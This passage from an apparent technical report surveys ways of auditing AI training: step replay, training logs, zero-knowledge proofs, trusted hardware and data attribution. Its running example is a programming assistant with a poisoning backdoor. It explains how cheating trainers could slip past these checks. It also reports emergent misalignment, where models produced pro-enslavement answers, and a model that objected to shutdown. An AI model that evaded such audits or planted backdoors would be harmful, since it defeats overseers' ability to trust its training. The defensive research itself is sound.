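An auditor can also repeat steps immediately, before the trainer moves on. In Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method from Seddik and colleagues, the trainer hands over the batch, the settings and the new weights after each step. The auditor starts from the weights the trainer had before that step and repeats the update for only the last layers of the network.

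This shortcut works because both parties calculate the gradient from the same old weights, so leaving the earlier layers unchanged does not affect the result for the last layers. After a second step, the earlier layers in the two copies differ and errors start to accumulate. In the researchers' tests, detection got worse when the auditor repeated several steps together.

They measure how much further a dishonest trainer's weights are from the auditor's than an honest trainer's would be, but do not report a detection rate. When the auditor checked only the final layer, the gap appeared with about 10% of the batch poisoned, except in Llama 3.2 1B, where it took 50%. Checking up to five more layers made the method more sensitive. However, the comparison covers only the layers that the auditor updates, so a trainer who edited earlier layers by hand could pass. The auditor also needs the same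 hardware as the trainer.

In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a program on the trainer's machine logs every update but repeats only about 1% of them. The program records fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch before each update, and fingerprints of the new weights and state afterwards. A number calculated from the completed record then determines whether the update is repeated, so the trainer cannot know in advance which updates will be checked. To check an update, the program repeats it from a copy of the old state and compares the results.

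Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed random table to get a much smaller set of numbers, and hashes those instead. A change to even a few weights will almost certainly change the hash. The hash at the start of each update must match the hash at the end of the previous one, so an unrecorded edit between updates would almost certainly show up as a mismatch.

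In tests that repeated 1% of updates, the system almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts known to make poisoning effective. This is a clear improvement on the 2023 memory test, which could not detect additions. But the experiments spread the altered data evenly over the run, and a single altered update would still go undetected 99 times out of 100.

The log also lets outsiders ask whether a particular passage was in the training data. The search can find any passage above a minimum length, even if the rest of the document differs, but it would miss a reworded passage.

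The main weakness is that the checking program runs on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume the trainer cannot forge, copy or modify it. This assumption may be reasonable for their main use, checking the claims in research papers. A large company with skilled engineers and a strong motive to cheat would be much harder to stop.

### What is missing for the largest models

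The four recent methods have worked only on models far smaller than the leading ones:

| Method | What the checker repeats | Models tested | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Steps (Seddik and colleagues) | Last layers, at every step | 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters | At best, about a third of training time |
| *SciCheck* (Nguyen and colleagues) | Ten random segments, plus a full reference run | 100,000 to 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining |
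| *OVIG* (Su and colleagues) | 5% of intervals | Up to 4 billion parameters, with 24.9 million trained in the cost test | 14.3% more computing |
| *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma) | About 1% of updates | 100 million to 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

If a $300 million training run is divided into 1,000 equal segments, repeating one segment costs $300,000. Ten checks would cost $3 million and give a 1% chance of finding a single altered segment. The verifier would also need suitable hardware. Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could repeat the segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier would then pick a shorter stretch between checkpoints, and they would repeat this process until the stretch was short enough for the verifier to repeat independently.

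Storage limits how close together the checkpoints can be. For a model with a trillion weights, one checkpoint takes 12 terabytes, assuming four bytes for each weight and four for each of its two running averages. A thousand checkpoints take 12,000 terabytes, which is a lot but probably affordable compared with the cost of training. Saving every step of a 500,000-step run would take 6 million terabytes. Wider spacing saves storage, but each check then takes more computation and, without exact repetition, is less strict. *Training Witnesses* avoids most of this problem by repeating updates immediately and then discarding the old state.

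Secrecy is also an obstacle, because the verifier normally needs the weights, the code and at least some of the data. Under proof-of-learning, a trainer can publish hashes of its training data first, then reveal only the data for the segments the verifier selects. A company might accept that for a few segments, but it would still have to hand over checkpoints of its most valuable model. Choi and colleagues propose running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Cryptographic proofs could hide the data altogether, but they would require much more computation.

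Reinforcement learning is even harder to check because the model generates new training data after each update. The 2023 method cannot calculate its seed from data that does not exist yet. The step-by-step methods need only the current batch, so they could in principle check that an update follows from the logged answers and scores, but neither has been tested on reinforcement learning.

Even a correct update would not show where the answers came from. A dishonest trainer could write a harmful answer by hand, give it a high score and log it as the model's own. The verifier could try to generate the answer again from the same checkpoint and random seed, but one rounding difference can change a word and then everything after it. The verifier could instead calculate how likely the checkpoint was to produce the logged answer. That might expose a clumsy fake, but not an answer the model could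 plausibly have written. If the task involved a live website, the verifier may be unable to repeat it.

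## Cryptographic proofs of training and trusted hardware

A verifier who repeats part of a training run has to see checkpoints and some of the data, which many developers will not allow. A developer can avoid this disclosure by publishing a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that it did a calculation correctly, which others can check without seeing the secret inputs. Alternatively, it can train on hardware that keeps the data hidden and signs a report of the code it ran. Both methods mainly support the fourth claim, that the weights came from the stated data by the stated procedure.

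### What the developer proves

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, set out the statement behind a zero-knowledge proof of training. In slightly simplified notation, it has three parts:

C_D = Com(D; ρ)

C_M = Com(M; r)

M = Train(D)

D is the dataset, M is the model and Train is the training algorithm with its settings. Com is a commitment, which works like a hash with a secret random number (ρ or r) mixed in, so that nobody can confirm a guess about the contents. The developer makes the algorithm and the commitments C_D and C_M public and keeps everything else secret. The developer then proves that running the algorithm on the committed dataset produces the committed model.

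The proof system needs three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, a cheating developer has almost no chance of getting the verifier to accept.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing about the data or the weights except that the statement is true.

### Why checking is cheaper than training

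Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum of products. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the developer claims that g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy sums to 9 over the four combinations in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The developer adds up over y and sends what is left, 7x + 1. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9.
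2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where 7x + 1 equals 36. The developer sends g(5, y) = 16y + 10. The values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, where 16y + 10 equals 74, and checks that g(5, 4) is also 74.

A developer who claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false line in the first step, such as 8x + 1. Two different straight lines meet at most at one point, so at a random x the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value. The developer then has to justify that value in the next step, and the last check fails. Real systems pick x from about 2^255 numbers, so it is practically impossible for a false total to pass by chance.

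A sum of about a million terms takes only 20 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs the value of g at one point, and the developer proves that value against its commitment. Random masks on the developer's messages keep them from revealing anything else.

### From commitment to verification

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a complete procedure for training a LoRA add-on. The company with the programming assistant could use it as follows:

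1. **Commit.** The company publishes the Merkle root of its 70,000 examples, a hash of the base model and a hash of a manifest that lists the algorithm and settings. The entry for each example includes its source, licence and preprocessing version.
2. **Train.** A public random seed determines which examples go into each batch, so anyone can recompute the selection. The company can instead keep the selection secret and prove only that every example belongs to the committed dataset.
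3. **Prove each update.** The proof covers the choice of batch, the gradient and the optimiser's state. It also contains hashes of the weights before and after, so nobody can slip in an extra update between two proofs.
4. **Combine the proofs.** The company proves that two of its proofs would both pass verification, which gives one proof in place of two. Repeating this reduces 10,000 proofs to one in 14 rounds.
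5. **Verify.** The customer checks the final proof against the published hashes.

The second step matters because a trainer who can choose the order of the data has some control over the result. The proof also starts from the base model, so it does not cover how the producer trained that model.

### Measured costs

Early proofs of training covered very simple models. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reported that for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, the prover needed close to an hour of preparation and then up to ten minutes of proving. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, a system that extended such proofs to an image-recognition neural network. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the systems below, handles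 much larger models but proves something different.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per update | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Size not stated; LoRA rank 8 | 16.8 seconds per update | 4.1 MB | 0.18 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds for one evaluation | 17 to 20 MB | About 0.4 seconds |

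Verification is fast in all three, and Kaizen's proof stays the same size however long the training lasts. The obstacle is the time needed to generate the proofs. At 15 minutes per update, proving 10,000 updates would take 104 days for a model that is tiny by current standards. Another system, which generates its proofs on graphics chips, takes less than a second per update for a network of about that size, but leading models are around 100,000 times larger.

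The fine-tuning figures look much better. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 updates, which would need about 15 hours of proving. But Akgül and colleagues do not name the base model or give its size, and a comparison with zkLLMPoT is a reason for caution. Liang and colleagues needed at least 41 seconds to prove a single forward pass (calculating the model's output, without any training) over 512 tokens. A training update on sequences of 2,048 tokens involves far more work, yet Akgül and colleagues' older system supposedly proves one in 16.8 seconds. Its base model may have been very small. Until somebody repeats the experiment on a named model, the figure is weak evidence that proofs are practical for ordinary fine-tuning.

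Another difficulty is that proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while training normally uses floating-point numbers (fractions that the computer rounds). Melissaris and colleagues therefore rewrote XGBoost, a popular method that builds a series of decision trees, to use fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. The fixed-point version's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

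Akgül and colleagues also use fixed-point numbers, and approximate some functions with lookup tables. Their check accepts any update within a small tolerance, and perplexity rose by 2.2%. The tolerance lets an attacker make small changes that pass the check, as it does when a verifier repeats training steps. They write that attempts to exploit this fail because the limit applies to every update, but they report no test of an attacker who accumulates small permitted errors over thousands of updates.

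### What zkLLMPoT proves

Although its full title calls it a proof of training, zkLLMPoT does not prove that any training took place. The auditor first chooses a way of scoring the model, such as its average error on a text. The developer then commits to the weights. Only after that does the auditor choose the test texts S, and the developer proves that

v = L(f(S))

where f is the committed model, L is the scoring rule and v is the claimed score. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer cannot tune the model to the test.

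This statement covers neither the training data nor the training algorithm. It is product evidence about a model that nobody outside the company can inspect. An auditor could use it to check that a model performs as advertised or refuses a set of harmful requests. The auditor could also measure the model's error on a particular passage, since an unusually low error suggests that the model memorised it. But the programming assistant would pass unless the auditor happened to test the comment that triggers the backdoor. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance.

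The method is fast because it leaves out the training. Its running time doesn't depend on the number of updates, and is an estimated 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The researchers estimated these times by timing the main operations separately on made-up inputs and adding up the results, not by running complete proofs. The estimates also exclude committing to the weights, which happens once per model and takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models. The proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, so an auditor would also want to know how closely the deployed model matches that copy.

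### Questions about hidden data

Once a developer has proved which committed dataset it used, an auditor can ask questions about that dataset without seeing it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea in a system called ZKAudit, which first proves that the model was trained on the committed dataset. The auditor then sends a function, and the developer runs it on the committed data and weights and publishes the answer with a proof. The cost was as low as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

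Suppose investigators find that an attacker controlled a certain code repository. The auditor could define F as the number of training examples whose recorded source is that repository, and the programming assistant's developer would prove that F(D) = 0. The developer can do this years after training, because the commitment still fixes the dataset. A proof of training also shows that the developer trained the model on that dataset and not a different one, which the absence proofs of Meiklejohn and colleagues, described earlier, could not show.

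The function can be anything a program can calculate. It could search for a phrase, ignore differences in spacing or run a classifier on every document, although complicated functions make the proof require more computation. Akgül and colleagues build simple rules of this kind into training, such as a maximum number of medical examples in each pass through the data. They report no violations, but a run that broke a limit could not have produced a valid proof.

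No auditor can check whether the data is harmless, because nobody can write a program that reliably determines this. A classifier can show only that every document scored below some limit, and the evidence on filters suggests that this does little to rule out well-disguised poison. Checking for code from the repository is easier, but the result depends on source labels that somebody entered. If a vendor copied code from the repository and labelled it as original work, F(D) would still be zero.

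Secrecy also makes a positive answer hard to interpret. If the classifier flags 40 documents, the auditor learns the number but can't read the documents to see whether they are false alarms. To find out, the auditor would need the developer to reveal them or allow a more specific question. But every answer reveals a little about the data, and a long series of narrow questions could expose what the developer wanted to hide, so the two sides need to agree on which questions are allowed.

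### Trusted hardware

The second approach relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected area of a processor. Atlas uses one to record a training pipeline. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the links between the two fields, classes enclaves and proof systems together as "trusted computers". Both can give an outsider a certificate that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input.

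An enclave does this through remote attestation, which typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the developer starts the enclave, the processor hashes the code as it loads it. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the developer cannot reuse an old report.
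4. The processor signs a report with the measurement, the random number and any results that the code wants to include.
5. The verifier checks the signature and certificate, and compares the measurement with a hash of the code it expects. It should also check that the firmware has no known security holes.

The measurement covers only what the processor loads at the start. It normally doesn't include the training data, so the training code has to hash every file it reads and put the result in the report, along with a hash of the final weights. The verifier also has to read the code or trust somebody who has, because a program with a bug or a hidden instruction gets a valid measurement too.

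Large models train mainly on graphics chips (GPUs), which an ordinary enclave does not protect. A confidential GPU has its own key and signs a report on its firmware and settings. The training software runs in a confidential virtual machine, in effect an enclave large enough for a whole operating system. The virtual machine checks the GPU's report before sending it any data, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. The GPU also blocks the host computer from reading its memory. In a large cluster, every chip must pass this check, and the connections between chips also need protection.

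Reported overheads stayed below 10% of training time for both Atlas and *PAL*M*. Akgül and colleagues put only the control software and batch selection in an enclave, which added 3% to 6%. These small-scale tests do not show what the overhead would be on the tens of thousands of linked chips used to train a leading model.

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke attestations of this kind. The chip makers responded that their products are not designed to withstand such attacks and that operators need to physically secure their servers. This answer is reasonable for a hospital that rents computers from a cloud provider it mostly trusts, but less reassuring for a regulator that wants evidence about a developer with its own data centre. In that case, the developer under suspicion has physical access to the machines.

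### Trust, cost and scale

A zero-knowledge proof requires trust in the cryptography and in the people who translated the training algorithm into equations, but not in the developer's staff, its machines or the chip maker. Melissaris and colleagues found mistakes in this translation in some earlier systems. Proof systems calculate with remainders, so with a modulus of 101, for example, −1 and 100 are the same number. Without extra checks, a cheating developer can pass off a negative result as a large positive one, make the worse of two options look better, and still produce a valid proof, because the equations don't correctly describe the training.

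Some proof systems also need a one-off setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who knew all of them could forge proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues can use an existing setup with more than 75 participants, which is secure as long as at least one participant was honest.

With trusted hardware, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's design and keys, the firmware and everyone who can physically reach the machine. But it adds only a few percent of overhead to training, whereas Kaizen needs 15 minutes to prove an update that a modern GPU can calculate in a fraction of a second. Only trusted hardware is therefore close to practical for pre-training a leading model. Cryptographic proofs are more realistic for small models. *ZKBoost* took between 19 and 53 minutes to prove the training of 100 decision trees on a fast network, depending on the dataset.

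The type of proof matters if a dispute may end up in court. *ZKBoost* is interactive, so the verifier has to take part while the developer proves the statement, and a record of the exchange would not convince anyone else. The two parties also exchanged between 52 and 154 gigabytes of data. Kaizen and ZKAudit produce a file that a court's own expert could check years later. A hardware report can be stored too, but anyone who extracts a chip's key can sign new reports and backdate them. An old report then needs a reliable timestamp, such as an entry in a public log, to show that it existed before the key leaked.

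### A valid proof with poisoned data

The programming assistant would pass verification with both methods, because the company did train on the file it committed to, including the ten bad examples. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list data poisoning as one of ZKAudit's two main limitations (the other is that the developer has to reveal the model's architecture).

The commitment also contains no independent evidence of where the data came from. Com(D) depends only on the files and a random number, so a file written by an attacker gives an equally valid commitment.

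Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) try to fill this gap in *ZKPROV* by having an authority, such as a hospital, approve and sign the dataset. Their system then ties the model to the signed data without proving each training step, which takes much less computation. They claim a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to that data. But exposure to approved data does not by itself rule out exposure to other data.

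The signature shows that the hospital approved the records, which is useful if the hospital checked them. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for programs that fetch data from the web. A trusted computer can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

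## Tracing a behaviour back to the training data

Suppose the company with the programming assistant has a complete, signed list of its data and proof that the weights came from that data by the stated procedure. The assistant then writes a login page with a security flaw for a customer, and an attacker exploits it. An investigator can look up all 70,000 fine-tuning examples but can't tell from the record which of them taught the assistant to write the flaw. Even perfect process evidence can therefore leave the cause of a harmful behaviour unknown. Researchers have tried to trace behaviours to the training examples that caused them, using methods known as training data attribution.

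### Retraining without the suspect

The ideal test of a suspected example z is to train the model again without it and compare the results:

effect of z = f(model trained on all the data) − f(model trained on all the data except z)

Here f is a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability that the assistant writes the flawed code. The test is called leave-one-out retraining. Applying it to every example would take 70,000 fine-tuning runs. Testing one example from a leading model's pre-training data would mean repeating the whole pre-training run. Chance differences between runs may also be larger than the effect of one example, so the investigator would have to repeat each test several times.

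Leave-one-out retraining can also miss the cause of a behaviour when the training data contains more examples than are needed to produce it. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. If an attacker plants 500, removing any one of them leaves 499, and the backdoor still works. The test would therefore give each poisoned document an effect of about zero, the same as a harmless document, even though removing all 500 would remove the backdoor.

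The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, solves this problem by averaging the effect of an example over every possible subset of the other data. The 500 documents would then share the responsibility equally. But *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, notes that calculating the value exactly takes 2^N training runs for N examples. Ten examples need 1,024 runs, and 70,000 examples need a number of runs with more than 21,000 digits.

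### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining from a model that has already been trained. They measure how the behaviour would change if z counted slightly more in training:

influence of z on f = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- **∇L(z)** is the gradient of the loss on z. It lists how much the model's error on z changes when each weight increases slightly.
- **H**, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average loss over the training data. It describes how strongly the data as a whole resists a change to the weights. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
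- **∇f** lists how much the measured behaviour changes with each weight. The ᵀ turns this column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number.

Multiplying the influence by −1/N gives the predicted effect of removing z from a dataset of N examples.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and always predicts θ. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on a number y is (θ − y)². The best θ is the average, 4. To estimate how much the 10 raised the prediction, we set f = θ, so ∇f = 1. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, and H is 2. The influence is −1 × ½ × (−12) = 6. Removing the 10 should change the prediction by 6 × (−¼) = −1.5, to 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, so the estimated change is in the right direction but too small.

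This error shrinks as the dataset grows, but large models introduce others. The formula assumes that the loss has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training before it does. H is also far too big to calculate, with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation of H called EK-FAC to apply the formula to models of up to 52 billion parameters. Among other things, they looked for the pre-training texts that made a model more likely to object to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared words with the model's answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with its crew.

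The influence was spread over many texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. For the eight questions the researchers plotted on the largest model, adding another copy of even the most influential sequence would have multiplied the answer's probability by less than 2.7. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples.

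Checking their estimates against retraining would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues checked them against a mathematical substitute that influence functions approximate more closely. They also searched only part of the pre-training data and did not cover fine-tuning. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. One reason they give is that changing the weights does not necessarily change behaviour.

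### How accurate the estimates are now

Recent methods are more accurate, mainly when the investigator controls the training run. Quirke and colleagues retrained GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) 400 times and compared the real changes with the predicted ones. The most accurate method, MAGIC, repeats the training run while saving intermediate states, then calculates backwards through every step. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed 50 training sequences one at a time and tested a method that follows the optimiser's state through training. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the method put the effects in the right order, and 0 means its order was no better than chance.

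| Method | Model | Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 400 retrained models | 0.98 |
| EK-FAC | GPT-2 | 400 retrained models | 0.26 |
| AdamW-influence | GPT-2 | 50 single removals | 0.85 |
| AdamW-influence, reduced version | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 50 single removals | 0.64 |
| AdamW-influence, reduced version | OLMo-3 (7 billion) | 50 single removals | 0.63 |

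The two tests are not directly comparable. EK-FAC scored 0.26 in the first but up to 0.70 on GPT-2 in the second, which used a very short run of 16 updates on 512 sequences. MAGIC ran out of memory on the two larger models when limited to the single chip that Liu and colleagues allowed each method.

They also ran three attribution methods on a model with 110 billion parameters, but measured only speed and memory use. EK-FAC processed 5.6 sequences of 512 tokens per second on four high-end chips. At that rate, processing a trillion tokens would take about 11 years, or four days on 4,000 chips if the work divided evenly. A large developer could do this, but nobody has shown that the resulting scores would be accurate for a model of that size.

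Attribution is more useful for finding influential groups of training data. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology with possible military uses. They then used the attribution method MAGIC to rank the tokens by their effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%.

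Tracing a fact to its sources is still harder when many documents repeat it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each fact from. When each fact appeared in only one document, EK-FAC found the right document 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found 45% of them. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%.

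The usual loss function is part of the reason a document that taught the model a fact well can appear unimportant. Its gradient for a word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. When the model is 99% sure of the answer, this factor makes the gradient a hundred times smaller. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and scored each document by its most relevant words alone, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

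Ordinary keyword search did well throughout, because the invented facts contained distinctive names. If investigators knew which comment triggers the programming assistant's flaw, they could also search the 70,000 examples for it and probably find all ten bad ones in seconds.

### Matching text is not a cause

OLMoTrace searches for text on a much larger scale. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the full training data of its OLMo models. The system compares a model's answer with 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds:

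1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A sorted index makes this fast, much as alphabetical order does in a dictionary.
2. It keeps the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and duplicate documents.
5. It ranks the documents by their relevance to the whole conversation.

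If an OLMo model says that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can see web pages that contain those words. But the model might have given the same answer without training on any of these pages, because thousands of others state the same fact in other words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as causes of the answer.

The search can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for code passages longer than about 15 tokens with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments that many other documents share. The search might therefore miss a poisoned example if the programming assistant reproduces its flaw with different variable names.

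Matches may also miss the part of an answer that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only 1% in its decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the gap. Still, the matches do little to explain why the model chose one side.

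### Use is not influence

A developer who logs every example during training doesn't have to guess whether the model saw a document. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents a system for this called FG-Trac. FG-Trac records each example's role (training, validation or test), when the pipeline processed it and which model version resulted. It then commits the logs to a blockchain through a Merkle root.

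FG-Trac's logging added less than 2% to training time and produced 1.2 gigabytes of records for a small image classifier trained on a standard set of 60,000 pictures. For a more complex model trained on brain scans, it made each pass through the data 2.5 to 2.9 times as long. A patient can use the system to check whether and when the model trained on their scan. FG-Trac assumes that the developer runs the logging honestly, so it would need trusted hardware or something similar to deal with a developer who bypasses it.

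These logs are good evidence that an example was used in training, but they can't identify which examples caused a behaviour, because every example in the training set was used. The programming assistant's log would have the same kind of entry for each of the ten poisoned examples as for the 69,990 others. An example can also be used without having any noticeable effect, for instance because the model had already learned what it teaches.

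FG-Trac adds contribution scores to fill this gap. It reported that one patient's scan supported the predictions for 22 other people and worked against those for 36. FG-Trac computes these scores by comparing gradients at a few checkpoints and leaves out H, a simplification that was less accurate in tests by Grosse and colleagues. The scores are therefore estimates, and a valid Merkle proof shows only that nobody has altered them since the system recorded them.

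### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Without a trustworthy log, an outsider can try membership inference, which uses the model's behaviour to test whether it was trained on a particular text. Models usually predict their training text better than similar new text, so the simplest test measures the model's loss on the text and reports a match if the loss is below a threshold.

A match is useful as evidence only if the test's false positive rate is known, which is how often it would report a match for a model that was not trained on the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this rate usually cannot be known. Suppose a novelist finds that a model has an unusually low loss on her book. The book may have been in the training data, or the loss may be low because the plot is conventional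 and many published reviews quote the book. To tell these explanations apart, she would need many models trained on the same data without her book. Only the developer could train them, and for a large model the cost would be too high even for the developer.

Membership tests try to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers often evaluate them by comparing training texts with texts published after training ended, which the model cannot have seen. But newer texts mention different people and events, so a test can separate the two groups by date. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple methods that never used the model did better than published membership tests on common test sets.

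We can know the false positive rate if someone randomizes part of the data before training. A publisher could write 1,000 versions of a meaningless sentence, each with a different random number, and put one chosen at random on its website. The chosen sentence is called a canary. A model that didn't train on the canary has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a lower loss on it than on all 999 unused versions. This is true however the model works and whatever else it trained on, because every version was equally likely to be chosen.

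Canaries have to be in place before anyone collects the data, so they cannot help the novelist with a model that already exists. The model also has to memorize the canary, which may require many copies, and a filter for duplicates or gibberish could remove those copies before training. Failing to detect a canary is therefore weak evidence that the text was absent from the training data.

A developer that shuffles its training data and records the order has a similar source of known randomness. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this order in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* to show that one model derives from another. Because a model's memory of its training data fades, its losses on the data correlate slightly with the recorded order. An independently trained model should show no such correlation, because the order was random. The researchers tested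 more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. For all but six, the probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million.

This test shows which training run a model came from, but not whether that run included a particular novel. It could have helped in a case like Cursor's unnamed base model if the base model's developer had kept a record of the order of its training data and could measure the new model's losses.

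### Misbehaviour without a guilty example

The methods described so far look for examples that resemble the harmful behaviour or contributed unusually strongly to it, but sometimes there may be no such example. Betley and colleagues showed this in work released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions about subjects other than programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans and advice that could injure the user. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these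 questions. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

In the control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code after the researchers rewrote the requests to give the user a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the combination of request and answer, perhaps because only the original version shows an assistant secretly harming its user.

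Models trained on only 500 different examples, rather than 6,000, were clearly less misaligned, even with the same number of training steps. Removing one example from the 6,000 would almost certainly change nothing. An investigator who read them all would find a coding flaw in each, but no passage about enslaving humans.

Part of the cause probably lies in pre-training. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that the effect involves an internal pattern in the model that also responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. If so, the fine-tuning examples brought out something the model had learned earlier from fiction and other texts. Blaming one dataset would then be partly arbitrary, since neither the pre-training data nor the fine-tuning data would have produced the behaviour on its own.

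Attribution can still help to reduce the effect. Quirke and colleagues describe work by Jaburi and others in which a language model scored many answers for misalignment and an attribution method traced the high scores back to training data. Filtering out that data reduced emergent misalignment as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text, and sometimes more. This shows that the removed examples contributed to the behaviour as a group, but not that any one of them was responsible.

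A complete list of training inputs does not by itself explain a model's behaviour. Betley and colleagues had the full list of fine-tuning data and still had to train several more models to learn which features of the data mattered. An explanation has to identify a change to the inputs that would have prevented the behaviour, and a claimant may have to prove the same thing in court.

### What a complete record still allows

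The retraining test is much more practical when a record gives the source of every example. Suppose investigators split the 50,000 purchased examples into two random halves and retrain without each half in turn. Both halves will almost certainly contain some of the ten bad examples, so if four or five are enough to create the backdoor, it may survive both tests. But if the record shows which annotator wrote each example, the investigators can remove one annotator's work at a time. With 40 annotators, this takes 40 fine-tuning runs, and the backdoor should disappear only when they leave out the dishonest annotator's work. If two annotators had each written enough bad examples, the investigators would have to remove both annotators' work at once.

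For pre-training data, even one such run would cost too much. Developers could train smaller models with and without the suspected source, but generalising from those to larger models would be risky, given the opposite trends with model size in the poisoning experiments.

Saved checkpoints can narrow the search to one part of training. If a behaviour is absent at the first of 1,000 checkpoints and present at the last, testing the middle one shows which half to search next. About ten tests locate the segment in which the behaviour appeared, provided it did not come and go. The training record shows which data the model processed in that segment. Those data may only have completed a change that began much earlier, so investigators should treat them only as possible causes.

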